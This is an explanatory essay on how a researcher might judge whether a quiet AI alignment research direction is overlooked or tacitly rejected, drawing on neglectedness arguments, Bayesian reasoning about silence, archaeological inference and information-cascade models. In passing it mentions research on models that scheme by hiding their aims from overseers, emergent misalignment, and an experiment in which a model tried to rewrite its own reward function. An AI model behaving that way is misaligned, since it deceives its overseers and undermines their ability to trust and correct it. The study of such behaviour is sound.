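# Overlooked or quietly discredited: how to read low activity in an alignment research direction

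## What low activity is and what can cause it

An AI alignment research direction with low activity has almost nobody in it. There are a few old papers or forum posts, nothing recent, and no group working on the problem full time. This may be because nobody has seriously tried the idea, in which case the first person to do so may get results quickly. It may also be because several people tried it, saw it fail and moved on without writing anything down, in which case a newcomer may spend a year finding out what those people already knew. The two situations look much alike to a researcher deciding whether to enter the field from outside.

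AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend. The hard part is doing this for systems that may come to know more than the people checking them.

A research direction is a line of work with a shared problem and method. One example is AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can decide questions the judge could not settle alone. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a yearly series of surveys, sorts the field into about seventy directions, which vary widely in size. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time researchers work on iterative alignment, the routine adjustment of a model's behaviour through training, and that three work on the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of what it means for two agents to be aligned.

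### Six ways a direction can end up empty

Few people may be working on a research direction because the field has overlooked it, for reasons unrelated to whether the idea is good. For example, the direction may fall between two academic disciplines or be unlikely to produce anything a company could sell.

In a tacit rejection, informed people have judged the idea unpromising but never published that judgement or their reasons. For example, a supervisor steers a student away in conversation, or a team drops a project after two bad months, and a literature search finds no record of either. An open refutation is easier to deal with because a newcomer can check the published argument or result that shows why the direction fails, provided they can find it. The team at Arb Research looked for critiques of each direction through forum links, citation lists and manual searches, and still thought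 its coverage of them was probably very poor. Technical critiques are also somewhat rare.

Some directions see little activity because a tool or resource they need is not yet available. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) described research on power-seeking, the tendency of an AI system to gather resources and influence as a means to its other goals, in roughly these terms. The models of 2024 were not capable enough to show much power-seeking, so experimenters had little to study. Delaney, Guest and Williams expected progress to get easier if later models did show it.

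A less obvious cause is that people still do the work but under another name, so a search for the old label misses it. Delaney and colleagues point out that some researchers study the safety of interacting AI systems under the name "cooperative AI". According to Arb Research, academics who work on what safety researchers call alignment sometimes call it "steerability" instead.

Lastly, the work may be finished. Almost nobody runs smallpox vaccination campaigns today, and that is no reason to start one.

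These causes call for different decisions. An overlooked direction is an opening for a new researcher. A blocked one may become an opening once the missing tool exists, and until then an extra researcher might do more good by building the tool. People are already working on an absorbed direction, so a newcomer should find them. If researchers rejected a direction, the decision depends on whether their reasons were good and still hold. Causes can also combine. For example, a few people may have rejected an idea in 2019 because they couldn't run the experiment on any existing model, and everyone who arrived later may never have heard of it.

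### Why neglect can look like an opportunity

Neglectedness means how few resources a problem or direction receives. Many people who choose problems for their social value take neglectedness as a sign that extra work is worth more. They expect diminishing returns because the first people in a direction tend to take the easy problems, so later arrivals get harder ones and achieve less.

Suppose R researchers already work in a direction, k measures how promising it is, and the total value of their work is k log(1 + R). The logarithm is only a convenient curve that flattens as it rises. One more researcher then adds roughly the slope of the curve, k/(1 + R), which is k/10 with nine people already there and k/100 with ninety-nine. If two directions of these sizes are equally promising, a newcomer does about ten times as much good in the smaller one.

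80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, built the same idea into a framework for comparing problems. It multiplies three ratios. Scale is the good done for each per cent of the problem solved. Solvability is the per cent of the problem solved for each 1% increase in resources. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources from each extra person or dollar. The inner terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra person or dollar. One extra person is a 10% increase in a group of ten and a 1% increase in a group of a hundred, so if scale and solvability are equal, that person does ten times as much good in the smaller group because of neglectedness alone.

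*Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising this framework, points out that if nobody has worked on a problem, one extra person is an infinite percentage increase and solvability is undefined. The framework therefore gives no answer for an empty direction, where a researcher might most want one. The formula with the logarithm avoids this because its slope at R = 0 is k. Its deeper problem is that it treats k and R as unrelated.

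Suppose instead that everyone in the field knows how promising each direction is and wants what the newcomer wants. They will keep moving to wherever one more person adds most, until k/(1 + R) has the same value, m, in every direction that has researchers. A direction with nine people then has k = 10m, and one with ninety-nine has k = 100m. The first has fewer people because it is a tenth as promising, and the newcomer does equally well in either. Any direction with k below m gets nobody, since even its first researcher would achieve more elsewhere, so the empty directions are the worst ones to join even though every direction has diminishing returns.

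No real field is that well informed. But the simple argument is valid only if researchers choose directions at random, and they don't do that either. The more they know, and the more their aims resemble the newcomer's, the weaker the case for working on a direction they have left empty.

Neglectedness is a fair way to choose between directions that already look equally promising, provided that other researchers know no more than the person choosing. But if two directions look alike to a newcomer and one has ten times as many people, those people may have noticed something the newcomer hasn't. The newcomer should move their estimate of k a little toward the crowd's, which removes some of the smaller direction's advantage.

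A separate difficulty is that returns can rise before they fall, because someone may first have to do a good deal of groundwork to find out which problems are easy or to make them approachable. *Against neglectedness* treats this as potentially a huge factor. In alignment, the groundwork might be a benchmark, shared code, or an agreed statement of the problem. Later researchers can build on it, so the tenth may well achieve more in a year than the first did.

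The essay also distinguishes problems that yield little or nothing until they are completely solved, such as eliminating an infectious disease. If solving such a problem takes a fixed amount of work, an early hour of work is worth the same as a late one. A lone researcher is in a worse position, because their early hours are worth something only if other people finish the job.

The most practical complaint in *Against neglectedness* is that neglectedness, as an initial rule of thumb, carries much less weight than even a shallow look at the problem itself. This seems right for research directions. Reading the three existing papers gives direct evidence about k, whereas a headcount gives evidence only through other people's choices. The essay adds that a few unusual people solve a disproportionate share of problems, so the match between person and problem can far outweigh any effect of crowding.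 80,000 Hours did not really dispute this. Its reply underneath the essay noted that its framework includes personal fit, which can make up to a hundredfold difference between causes. That would be ten times the gap between the nine-person and the ninety-nine-person direction.

A research direction's neglectedness counts in its favor only if the newcomer has some idea why few people work on it, and that reason is unrelated to the direction's merits.

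### Why it can look like a warning

The opposite reading assumes that the field is usually well informed. Alignment researchers read the same forums and go to the same workshops, and many of them are actively looking for something new to work on. If a direction were good, someone would have taken it up. On this view, a direction that nobody works on most likely has a k below m, and no refutation has been published only because nobody thought one worth writing.

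Low activity suggests that a direction has been quietly discredited only if people competent to judge it looked at it and stayed away because of what they saw. If a company researcher avoids a topic because it makes bad publicity, that absence is not evidence against the idea.

Low activity can also arise because many current researchers joined the field after an idea was proposed. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year. If headcount grows at that rate, it doubles in a little under four years, so at least half of today's researchers joined in the last four years. Some of them have never seen the older ideas. They also missed the conversations in which earlier researchers dismissed those ideas, so their enthusiasm for an old idea is weak evidence that the objections no longer apply.

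### Counting the people

Both readings depend on R, and the available figures for it are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, for the year to 30 November 2025. Its estimates of full-time researchers are mostly ranges, and some are very wide. The estimate for Guaranteed-Safe AI, which tries to give AI outputs a quantitative guarantee against a formal safety specification, is 10 to 100. A newcomer who ranks directions by such numbers can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, as large as the whole advantage in the worked example.

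Overlaps between entries make the totals unreliable too. The survey has one entry for the theory of aligning multiple AI systems, with about 10 researchers, and another for tools to do it, with 10 to 15. Seven of the nine people listed under tools are also listed under theory. Adding the entries gives 20 to 25, but the number of distinct people could be much lower.

Growth is also hard to interpret. The survey contained about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research says that the field had grown and that its team had also searched harder. At 20% growth a year, most of the increase from 2024 to 2025 must come from the harder search.

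The survey can also contain plain errors. AE Studio, a company that prototypes neglected alignment ideas, found that its entry listed three papers under titles that did not exist, although the links led to real papers. The entry also listed a critique that nobody had written, with a placeholder instead of a link. The commenter from AE Studio suspected that a language model had made up the titles and the critique. The entry now has the right titles and lists no critique. The invented critique was the more serious error, because a newcomer could have thought that somebody had already rebutted the idea in print when nobody had published an objection.

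### What three AI companies published, 2022 to 2024

Counting papers avoids guesses about who works on what, but has other problems. Delaney and colleagues collected the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They read through the companies' websites and ran a keyword search on the titles of preprints whose first author worked at one of the companies. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the best-fitting of eleven areas. The count is now more than two years old and useful mainly as history, but Delaney and colleagues were unusually explicit about their method and made forecasts that can be tested against later evidence.

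Thirty-one of the papers (39%) were on better human feedback. Another 19 were on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs. Only one (1%) was on model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately build to show a flaw, such as deceptiveness, so that they can study it and test remedies. None were on multi-agent safety, which concerns harm from interactions between AI systems.

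That count of zero is largely a result of the search rules. Google DeepMind researchers had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation and similar tendencies among interacting AI agents, and the company had a whole team for game theory and multi-agent research. The search missed papers of this kind because the first author worked elsewhere, the company's website did not link to them, or the title lacked the right keywords. Senior figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind also sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit that funds such work. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge all this and conclude that their count understates what the companies were doing.

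Assigning each paper to only one area matters most when an area has few papers. Under power-seeking, the study discusses an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, and notes that this overlaps with model organisms. Moving one paper from power-seeking to model organisms would double the count for model organisms. An earlier version of the study also left out relevant papers because of a bug in the code, which the authors fixed in September 2024.

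No search rule could have caught the work that companies never publish. A company may keep a safety result to itself because publishing it would help competitors or attackers, or because nobody wants to write the paper. Delaney and colleagues dealt with this by asking what a company stood to gain from each kind of research, whether or not it published any. They considered reputation, regulation, and whether the research would also improve the product. This approach is sensible because a company with strong reasons to do some kind of research may well be doing a good deal of it without publishing, while a lack of papers from a company with few such reasons is more likely to reflect a real lack of research.

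They found that companies had weak reasons to work on multi-agent safety. When a single AI system fails, the public can see which company it belongs to. When several companies' systems interact badly, nobody may know whom to blame, so companies risk less damage to their reputations and regulators have less basis for holding any one of them responsible. Joint testing would also require rivals to work together, which might raise antitrust concerns. But the research could still be useful to companies, because they were starting to sell agents that would have to deal with one another.

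Model organisms looked worse from a company's point of view. News of a deliberately misaligned model could alarm the public, the results could encourage regulation, and a company that had found a flaw through its own research would be more exposed to a negligence claim.

Safety by design covers attempts to replace current training methods with something developers could know in advance to be safe, for instance through mathematical proof. Its benefits were too distant to help with anyone's next product. The three authors expected companies to still have little incentive to work on any of the three areas, and thought progress might be slow without money or effort from governments, philanthropists or universities.

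### What happened to the neglected areas

For the figures below, Delaney and colleagues counted papers from three companies, while Arb Research estimated the number of researchers across the whole field. The two sets of categories match only roughly.

| Area | Company papers, January 2022 to July 2024 (Delaney and colleagues) | Full-time researchers, year to November 2025 (Arb Research) |
|---|---|---|
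| Human feedback | 31 | more than 500 (iterative alignment) |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 100–200 (reverse engineering) |
| Safety by design | 2 | 10–100 (Guaranteed-Safe AI); 1–10 (Scientist AI) |
| Model organisms | 1 | no separate entry |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 10 (theory); 10–15 (tools) |
| Control | 0 | 5–50 |

Multi-agent safety, or at least its core of theory and tools, was still small at the end of 2025, though it had become more visible. Arb Research gave it a new top-level heading that year, with further entries on topics such as social contracts and whose values an AI system should follow. For 2026 there is a sign of official attention, though this doesn't show how many people work in the area. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which includes "Multi-Agent Stability" among its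 ten principles. It is harder to say whether companies still neglect the area, because the 2025 estimates do not separate company staff from everyone else, but Google DeepMind is among the funders of both the theory and the tools.

Control, the set of measures that keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned, also had no company papers in the 2024 study. But Delaney and colleagues saw no particular reason for companies to avoid it, and expected them to take it up if outside researchers showed promising results. By late 2025, Arb Research listed 22 outputs on control and named all three companies among those working on it. Two areas with no company papers in the 2024 study thus developed quite differently, and the analysis of incentives had given some indication that they would.

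The forecast for model organisms did less well. By the 2025 survey, much of the work had moved under other headings. The survey has no entry called "model organisms", so someone who searched only for that label might conclude that the direction had died. One of the new headings is emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave broadly. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 50 researchers work on this and lists 17 outputs, including the paper *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. It estimates that another 30 to 80 work on evaluations of deception and 30 to 60 on evaluations of scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its overseers. Many of those people test ordinary models and do not build flawed ones, so adding up the ranges would overstate the size of the direction. Even so, the companies were clearly involved.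 The survey lists an Anthropic study that tries out lie detectors on a range of dishonest models, and OpenAI research into what causes emergent misalignment.

Delaney and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They noted that Anthropic researchers pioneered model organisms and might continue the work whatever the incentives. But they left the values of companies' staff and leaders out of the analysis because nobody could say how those values would turn into research priorities. In this case, the values may have mattered more than the incentives.

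The forecast about safety by design has held up for company funding. Arb Research lists no AI companies among the funders of Guaranteed-Safe AI or Scientist AI, a proposal to build systems that model the world without acting in it. But the area was fairly well funded overall, despite having hardly any company papers. Even in 2024, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency was putting £59 million into a programme on Guaranteed Safe AI.

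The same area also included agent foundations, which tries to put concepts such as agency and optimisation on a mathematical footing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, historically one of its main proponents, had recently moved away from it, saying publicly that it doubted the work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". This rejection was explicit, but it did not refute the direction. The institute objected to how long the work would take, so someone who expects to have more time, or who has found a way to go faster, could accept this objection and still take up the work.

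## How much silence proves

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute publicly explained why it had moved away from agent foundations. If it had stopped without explanation, outsiders would have seen only a gap in the record and had to guess the cause. Historians, archaeologists and geologists often face such gaps, and their debates help show when a gap counts as evidence and how strong that evidence is.

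Missing evidence counts against a claim when the evidence would probably have turned up if the claim were true. The familiar maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence overlooks this. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the maxim's earliest known use to an 1895 paper that credited it to the geologist Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell rightly ignored the maxim when he argued against geologists who believed that the sea had once covered the land and that drifting ice had dropped foreign boulders there. He answered that such a sea would have left traces all over the country, and that hardly any had turned up.

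### The odds calculation

Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In this form the rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. Here the observation is that a research direction is quiet, with no visible recent work and no published refutation. A newcomer estimates how often good ideas go quiet, divides that by how often bad ideas do, and multiplies the prior odds that the direction is good by the result. If nine in ten good ideas and nine in ten bad ones go quiet, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

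Suppose a newcomer gives an idea a 20% chance of being good before checking how many people work on it. Suppose also that few people would be working on it with probability 0.5 if it were good and 0.9 if it were bad. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Finding that few people work on the idea then multiplies the odds that it is good by about 0.56, from 0.25 to about 0.14, so the chance falls from 20% to about 12%. That is a real drop, but someone who would spend three months on a one-in-five chance may well spend them on one in eight.

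If the field is instead so small that most good ideas never get a first researcher, a good idea is quiet with probability 0.85. The likelihood ratio rises to about 0.94, and the chance that the idea is good falls only to about 19%. The newcomer sees the same empty page of search results as before but should barely change their estimate.

A different record might show that several groups published on the idea for two years and then all stopped at once. Say the probability of such an abrupt stop is 0.1 if the idea is good and 0.8 if it is bad. The likelihood ratio is then 0.125, and the chance that the idea is good falls from 20% to about 3%. This result depends heavily on the 0.1. If a single funder had paid for all the groups and then closed, the work would have stopped whether or not the idea was good. Both probabilities would be near 1, and the chance would stay near 20%.

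The 0.5 in the first calculation combines the chance that someone has seriously tried a good idea with the chance that a newcomer would hear about a good result. If the first is 0.6 and the second is 0.8, the newcomer would hear with probability 0.48, so a good idea would be quiet about half the time. If either figure drops to 0.1, a good idea will be quiet more than nine times in ten, about as often as a bad one. Silence therefore counts against an idea only where people would probably have tried it and the newcomer would probably have heard.

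Coverage is the chance that a particular person would have heard about a test or refutation if one had happened. It depends on the person as much as on the field, so two people can be right to draw different conclusions from the same silence.

Missing arguments can count against an idea, as missing results can. *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) gives a Bayesian justification for treating the lack of an argument for a claim as an argument against it, under certain conditions. If an idea's supporters have spent years trying to explain how it would work, without success, that is some evidence that it wouldn't. The lack of an explanation is much weaker evidence if nobody has tried to give one.

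### "If that were true I would have heard about it by now"

Sanford Goldberg, a philosopher at Northwestern University, has studied the everyday version of this reasoning. In an opinion piece for the Illinois Times, he wrote that someone who hasn't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can be confident that it is still standing. But a friend of his wrongly concluded by the same reasoning that extreme world poverty could not have fallen much in two decades, because he would have heard. Poverty had fallen a great deal, with little news coverage.

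A newcomer whose search on a quiet direction turns up nothing can apply Goldberg's sentence in two ways. They can reason "If this idea worked, I would have heard," which suggests the idea is bad, or "If somebody had shown that it fails, I would have heard," which suggests it is untried. The stronger inference is the one about the result they were more likely to hear of. That is usually success, because researchers are more willing to publish good results. The silence is then better evidence that nobody has made the idea work than that nobody has tried.

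Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list five conditions that Goldberg sets for drawing a conclusion from silence. The person must have a source to rely on, the source must report reliably on the subject, and enough time must have passed for it to do so. The source must also have been silent, and the person must be in a position to receive its reports. Each condition is harder to meet in a young research field than for someone reading a daily newspaper.

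Hardly anyone in AI alignment has the job of finding out which ideas failed. Arb Research's yearly survey comes closest, but Arb had little confidence in its coverage of critiques.

People who know about a failure may have reasons to keep quiet. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* uses a Bayesian model to study what listeners should infer when a source doesn't speak. It suggests that silence often reflects a conflict between what the source wants its audience to believe and outside limits on what it may say. A company researcher who isn't allowed to discuss internal projects will stay silent about successes and failures alike, so an outsider can infer little from the silence. An academic with a rival theory, however, has good reason to publish a refutation. If several such rivals have looked closely at an idea and published nothing against it, that is modest evidence that they found no decisive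 objection.

Silence can also mean that a result hasn't been reported yet. In a 2023 Iran Daily interview, *Scholars need brutally honest feedbacks to keep them honest*, Goldberg pointed out that the *New York Times* cannot be expected to know what happened in Chicago fifteen minutes ago. In research, the delay can be months or years. A successful project usually ends with a paper, so there is a rough date when news of it can be expected. A failing project may have no clear end, because its members gradually spend less time on it and may never report the result.

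The condition that the source has been silent needs checking, because a newcomer who searches for "alignment" but never for "steerability" can miss relevant papers and wrongly conclude that the field has been silent.

The last condition is the hardest for an outsider to meet. Goldberg gives the example of someone who fails it because they are in a house in Michigan's Upper Peninsula with no internet or newspapers. Pedersen and Kallestrup agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert that relevant evidence must spread beyond the source that first picks it up. Alignment researchers learn much of what they know about each other's work through shared documents, private chat channels and office conversations. A memo on why an idea failed may go to only six people in one building, leaving everyone else as uninformed about that failure as the person in Goldberg's example.

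### How quickly the doubts multiply

Timothy McGrew, another philosopher, analysed the arguments that historians make when a writer fails to mention an event. He divided the chance of finding a record into three probabilities: that the author would have noticed the event if it happened, that the author would have recorded it after noticing it, and that the record would have survived and historians would know of it. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* sets these out with worked numbers. Multiplying the three gives a minimum for the chance of finding evidence, since evidence might also turn up in some other way.

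The product of three fairly high probabilities can be low. If each is 0.9, the product is 0.73, and silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, the product is 0.30, and silence raises that probability only to 59%.

The same questions apply to a failed research project. Its members would have to recognise that the idea was at fault, not just their execution of it. They would then have to write this down, and a newcomer would have to be able to find what they wrote. If we give these three steps illustrative probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, the chance that a newcomer could find a record of the failure is about 0.08. For someone who began with even odds that such a failure had occurred, finding no record would raise the probability that it hadn't from 50% to about 52%. Silence is weak evidence here mostly because the failure is unlikely to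 be written up, so a better search engine would not help much.

The argument from silence is weaker still when newcomers learn about a field second hand, as they often do. Milstead's example is Walter Cassels, a Victorian critic of Christianity. Eusebius, a fourth-century church historian, never mentions that Papias, a second-century bishop, knew the Gospels of Luke and John. Cassels inferred that Papias did not know them, and that these Gospels therefore either did not exist yet or had no authority. His inference depends on both Papias and Eusebius noticing the fact, recording it and leaving a text that survived, so six probabilities have to be multiplied. If each is 0.6, the silence raises the probability of Cassels's conclusion from 50% to only about 51%.

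Milstead's estimates are low mainly at the recording step, where he gives each writer at most 0.4. Papias was collecting sayings from oral tradition. Eusebius wanted to settle which disputed books belonged in the Bible and had little reason to list mentions of the undisputed ones. Multiplying Milstead's six estimates gives less than 4%, so Cassels should have concluded almost nothing from the silence.

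A newcomer who relies on a survey of the field is in much the same position as Cassels. Arb Research set out to describe current work, so it had little reason to mention a project dropped in 2021, even if everyone on the survey team knew about it.

Silence can be stronger evidence in a research field than in ancient history, because several people may know about the same failure. If ten people know, and each has an independent 5% chance of writing about it where a newcomer would look, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. But colleagues who talk to each other seldom decide independently, so the real chance is probably lower.

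### How hard somebody has looked

Archaeologists trust missing evidence more than most scientists do. *Inference from absence* (Wallach, 2019) gives the example of Et-Tell, a mound in Palestine that scholars generally took to be the biblical city of Ai. Marquet-Krause dug there in the early 1930s and reported no remains from the Middle or Late Bronze Age. Many scholars concluded that the conquest of Ai in the Book of Joshua never happened, and a larger dig thirty years later confirmed the result. A settled population leaves a lot of broken pottery, and pottery lasts, so a careful dig would very probably have found some if people had lived there in those periods.

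Wallach, adapting a model by the philosopher Elliott Sober, puts this into a formula. Let p be the chance that a trace exists if people lived at a site, q the chance that a stray trace exists even though nobody did, and α the chance that a search finds a trace if there is one. After a fruitless search, the likelihood ratio in favour of "nobody lived here" is:

(1 − αq) / (1 − αp)

The first three rows below use values that Wallach discusses. The last row applies the formula, with illustrative values, to a search for signs that somebody tried a research idea and gave up. In every row, q is 0.1.

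| Search | α | p | Likelihood ratio | An even chance of "nothing there" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful excavation | 0.8 | 1 | 4.6 | 82% |
| One walk over the surface | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| Search for a rare fossil | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| Thorough search for a failed project | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 52% |

Palaeontologists have good reason to be cautious about inferring extinction from missing fossils. In 1938 somebody caught a live coelacanth near the coast of South Africa. Palaeontologists had believed that this fish died out in the Cretaceous because they had found no trace of it in later rocks.

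The argument can also be very strong. When a search would almost certainly find evidence if the claim were true, the denominator approaches zero and the ratio grows without limit. McGrew makes the same point about historical texts, but he thinks arguments from their silence rarely come close to this strength.

A newcomer's afternoon of searching is like the single walk over the surface, but the table shows why even a much more thorough search may not help. If a failed project has only a one-in-five chance of leaving any public trace, finding nothing proves about as little as it does in the search for a rare fossil, even when the search would find four-fifths of the traces. To learn more, the newcomer needs evidence that was never made public.

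How much an empty record proves also depends on the size of the work. Wallach notes that nomads are hard to detect because they carry few belongings and keep moving. A summer project by one student likewise leaves few traces, while a programme with staff, a budget and a website leaves many, as a town does. An empty record is therefore quite good evidence that nobody has run a large programme on an idea, but it does little to rule out a few months' work.

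The q in the formula covers misleading traces. Archaeologists often disregard a single potsherd in the wrong layer, because digging and erosion move objects between layers. The equivalent for a research direction is a confident forum comment from somebody who never tried the idea, which a newcomer could easily mistake for evidence of a serious attempt.

### Why newcomers should react less than insiders

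Not hearing of a failed attempt tells an insider more than it tells a newcomer. An insider hears about failures over lunch, reads drafts that never become papers and knows whom to ask, while a newcomer sees mostly published work. Suppose it is equally likely that somebody competent tried an idea and gave up or that nobody has tried it. The insider would have heard of a failed attempt with probability 0.6, and the newcomer with probability 0.05. If neither has heard of one, the insider should lower their estimate of the chance of a failed attempt from 50% to about 29%, and the newcomer only to about 49%.

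Good news also reaches newcomers later. The 0.5 used for good ideas in the first odds calculation might suit an insider, who would often know about promising unpublished work. A newcomer might need 0.85. If both use 0.9 for bad ideas, the insider's confidence in the idea falls from 20% to 12%, and the newcomer's only to 19%. So the newcomer has less reason than the insider to write the idea off, and also less reason to believe that nobody has worked on it.

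Insiders can misjudge their coverage too. In the Iran Daily interview, Goldberg worried that he may not have the coverage he thinks he has, because many of the newspapers he reads lean to the left. Someone at one company may know about every failed project there and almost none at a rival. A researcher who joined the field in 2024 may know no more than a newcomer about what people tried and dropped in 2019. Relying on "I would have heard" also involves very little exchange of arguments, as Hundleby (2021) points out in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, so an insider can dismiss an idea without considering the case for it.

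Geology offers one way to check coverage. Rocks from between about 1.6 and 1 billion years ago lack the usual traces of plate movement, and Robert Stern, whose work Brewer discusses, argues that the Earth's plates largely paused during that time. Critics can reply that something later destroyed the traces. Stern answers that traces from earlier and later periods have survived, so traces from the middle should have survived too.

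A newcomer can also check whether a research group published its failures on similar projects before and after the period in question. If it did, its silence about this idea suggests that it had no failure to report, but silence from a group that has never published a failure means very little. Brewer notes that Stern's argument fails if something specific to the middle period destroyed the evidence. In a company, that might be a decision not to publish on one commercially sensitive topic.

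Brewer also argues that an absence of evidence can be worth acting on even when it is only a weak sign. If geologists provisionally accept that the traces are missing because plate movement had stopped, anyone who disagrees has to explain what happened to them. One proposal is that erosion removed a telltale rock called blueschist, and another is that a hotter Earth recycled its crust faster. Geologists can then test each explanation.

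This is good advice about what to investigate, but it doesn't make the silence stronger evidence. A newcomer could assume for a week that a quiet direction is quiet because it fails, write down the most likely way for it to fail, and look for signs of that failure. Until they find some, their estimate should stay close to the 19%.

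## How a few rejections become a field's silence

Suppose a hundred capable researchers know about an idea and none of them works on it. If each had examined it separately and decided against it, the idea would almost certainly be bad. But most of them may have stayed away because others did, in which case perhaps only two or three of them, or none, evaluated the idea.

Economists call this an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that this can happen even when everyone reasons perfectly and nobody cares about fitting in.

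### How two people can decide for everyone

In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to take up an idea. Before anyone has evidence, the idea is equally likely to be good or bad, and it is worth taking up only if it is more likely good than bad. Each person has one private piece of evidence, called a signal. Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time. People can see what everyone before them chose, but not the evidence behind those choices.

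The first person has only her own signal, so she follows it. The second person can work out her signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch have people in that position toss a coin, but the arithmetic is simpler if they follow their own signal.

The first two choices then reveal the first two signals. If both people stayed away, the third knows that both signals were unfavourable. A favourable signal of her own would cancel only one of them, so she stays away whatever her signal is. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her choice, and he and everyone after him face the same decision she did. If the first two people chose differently, their signals cancel and the third person is in the same position as the first.

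| First two signals | Chance if the idea is good | Chance if the idea is bad | What the third person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both favourable | 0.49 | 0.09 | Takes it up, whatever her signal |
| One of each | 0.42 | 0.42 | Follows her own signal |
| Both unfavourable | 0.09 | 0.49 | Stays away, whatever her signal |

The first pair to agree decides for everyone after them, and pairs that disagree only delay the decision. The chance that people wrongly reject a good idea is therefore 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. With coin tosses it is about 25%, because someone with favourable evidence may lose the toss and stay away, and later people cannot tell that the evidence was favourable.

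A person deciding alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying does help. But most of what the group knows stays private. If a hundred people pooled their signals, they would almost never reject a good idea.

Good and bad ideas are equally common in this model, so 16% is also the chance that an idea is good when everyone has stayed away from it. Together, the hundred absences have a likelihood ratio of about 0.18, the same as two unfavourable signals. A newcomer who mistook them for a hundred separate unfavourable signals would use a ratio smaller than 10⁻³⁶.

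A cascade can even start with no judgements at all. If everyone begins by giving the idea a 20% chance, a favourable signal raises that only to 37%, still below the 50% at which people in the model take up an idea. The first person stays away whatever her evidence, and so does everyone after her. Their absence then reflects only the idea's poor starting reputation. Real researchers often work on ideas with less than an even chance of success, but the same thing happens at any threshold if an idea starts far enough below it.

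### Why it matters who decides first

The order in which signals arrive can determine whether people take up an idea. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later review of the theory, points out that everybody takes up the idea if two favourable signals are followed by two unfavourable ones, but rejects it if the same four signals arrive in reverse.

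The cascade starts even sooner if the first person is slightly better informed than the rest. Suppose her signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70%. The second person now defers to her even if his own signal disagrees, and so does everyone after him. The chance of shutting out a good idea rises from 16% to 29%, even though nobody has become worse informed. In a research field, the first person might be a respected senior researcher who says at a workshop that an idea looks hopeless. According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court avoided this problem by voting in reverse order of seniority.

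The review also describes patients waiting for a transplant who refused good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. An earlier patient may have had a reason that applied only to them, but later patients see only that the kidney was refused.

Cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence. In the worked example, one public result as strong as a single person's signal would cancel one of the two unfavourable signals. The next person with favourable evidence would then act on it, even if a thousand people had stayed away before her. A newcomer who publishes a modest encouraging result could therefore reopen a direction if people have stayed out because of a cascade.

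### When refusals are invisible

The standard model assumes that everyone can see who turned an idea down. In research, a newcomer can see who publishes on an idea but usually cannot see who considered it and declined. Herrera and Hörner study this situation in terms of investment in *Biased Social Learning*. An observer who sees no investment cannot tell whether people chose not to invest or never had the chance. A newcomer has a similar problem telling a tacitly rejected idea from an overlooked one.

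In *Social learning with partial and aggregate information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck (2024) tested how people behave in such a situation. Their 195 participants, mostly University College London students, decided whether to invest in a project that was equally likely to be good or bad. Each had a signal that was right 70% of the time. They knew how many people had already invested, but not how many had declined or how far along the queue they were themselves.

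In theory, someone who has a favourable signal and sees no investors should still invest, because they may be near the front of the queue, where a lack of investors means little. The case for investing weakens as the group grows, because a person in a large group is less likely to be near the front. Cavatorta and colleagues calculate the odds that the project is good as 1.48 in a group of three, 1.03 in a group of ten and 1.001 in a group of nineteen.

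The participants invested less than they should have. With a favourable signal and no visible investors, they invested 71% of the time in groups of three, 46% in groups of ten and 41% in groups of nineteen. The last two figures matter less, because the odds were so close to even that a wrong choice made little difference. But when participants in groups of ten could see two investors, the odds were about 1.6 and they still invested only 60% of the time.

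Students betting on a computer's random draws are a poor model of researchers choosing what to work on for the next two years. The students also didn't know how long the project had been available, whereas a researcher usually knows how old an idea is. An idea that nobody has taken up deserves more suspicion after ten years than after ten weeks. Even so, the experiment suggests that people may treat an empty field as worse news than it is.

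### What departures reveal

People who worked on an idea for a year know more about it than people who never started, so their departure deserves more attention. *Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game* (Murto and Välimäki, 2011) models people who are already at work and must decide when to stop.

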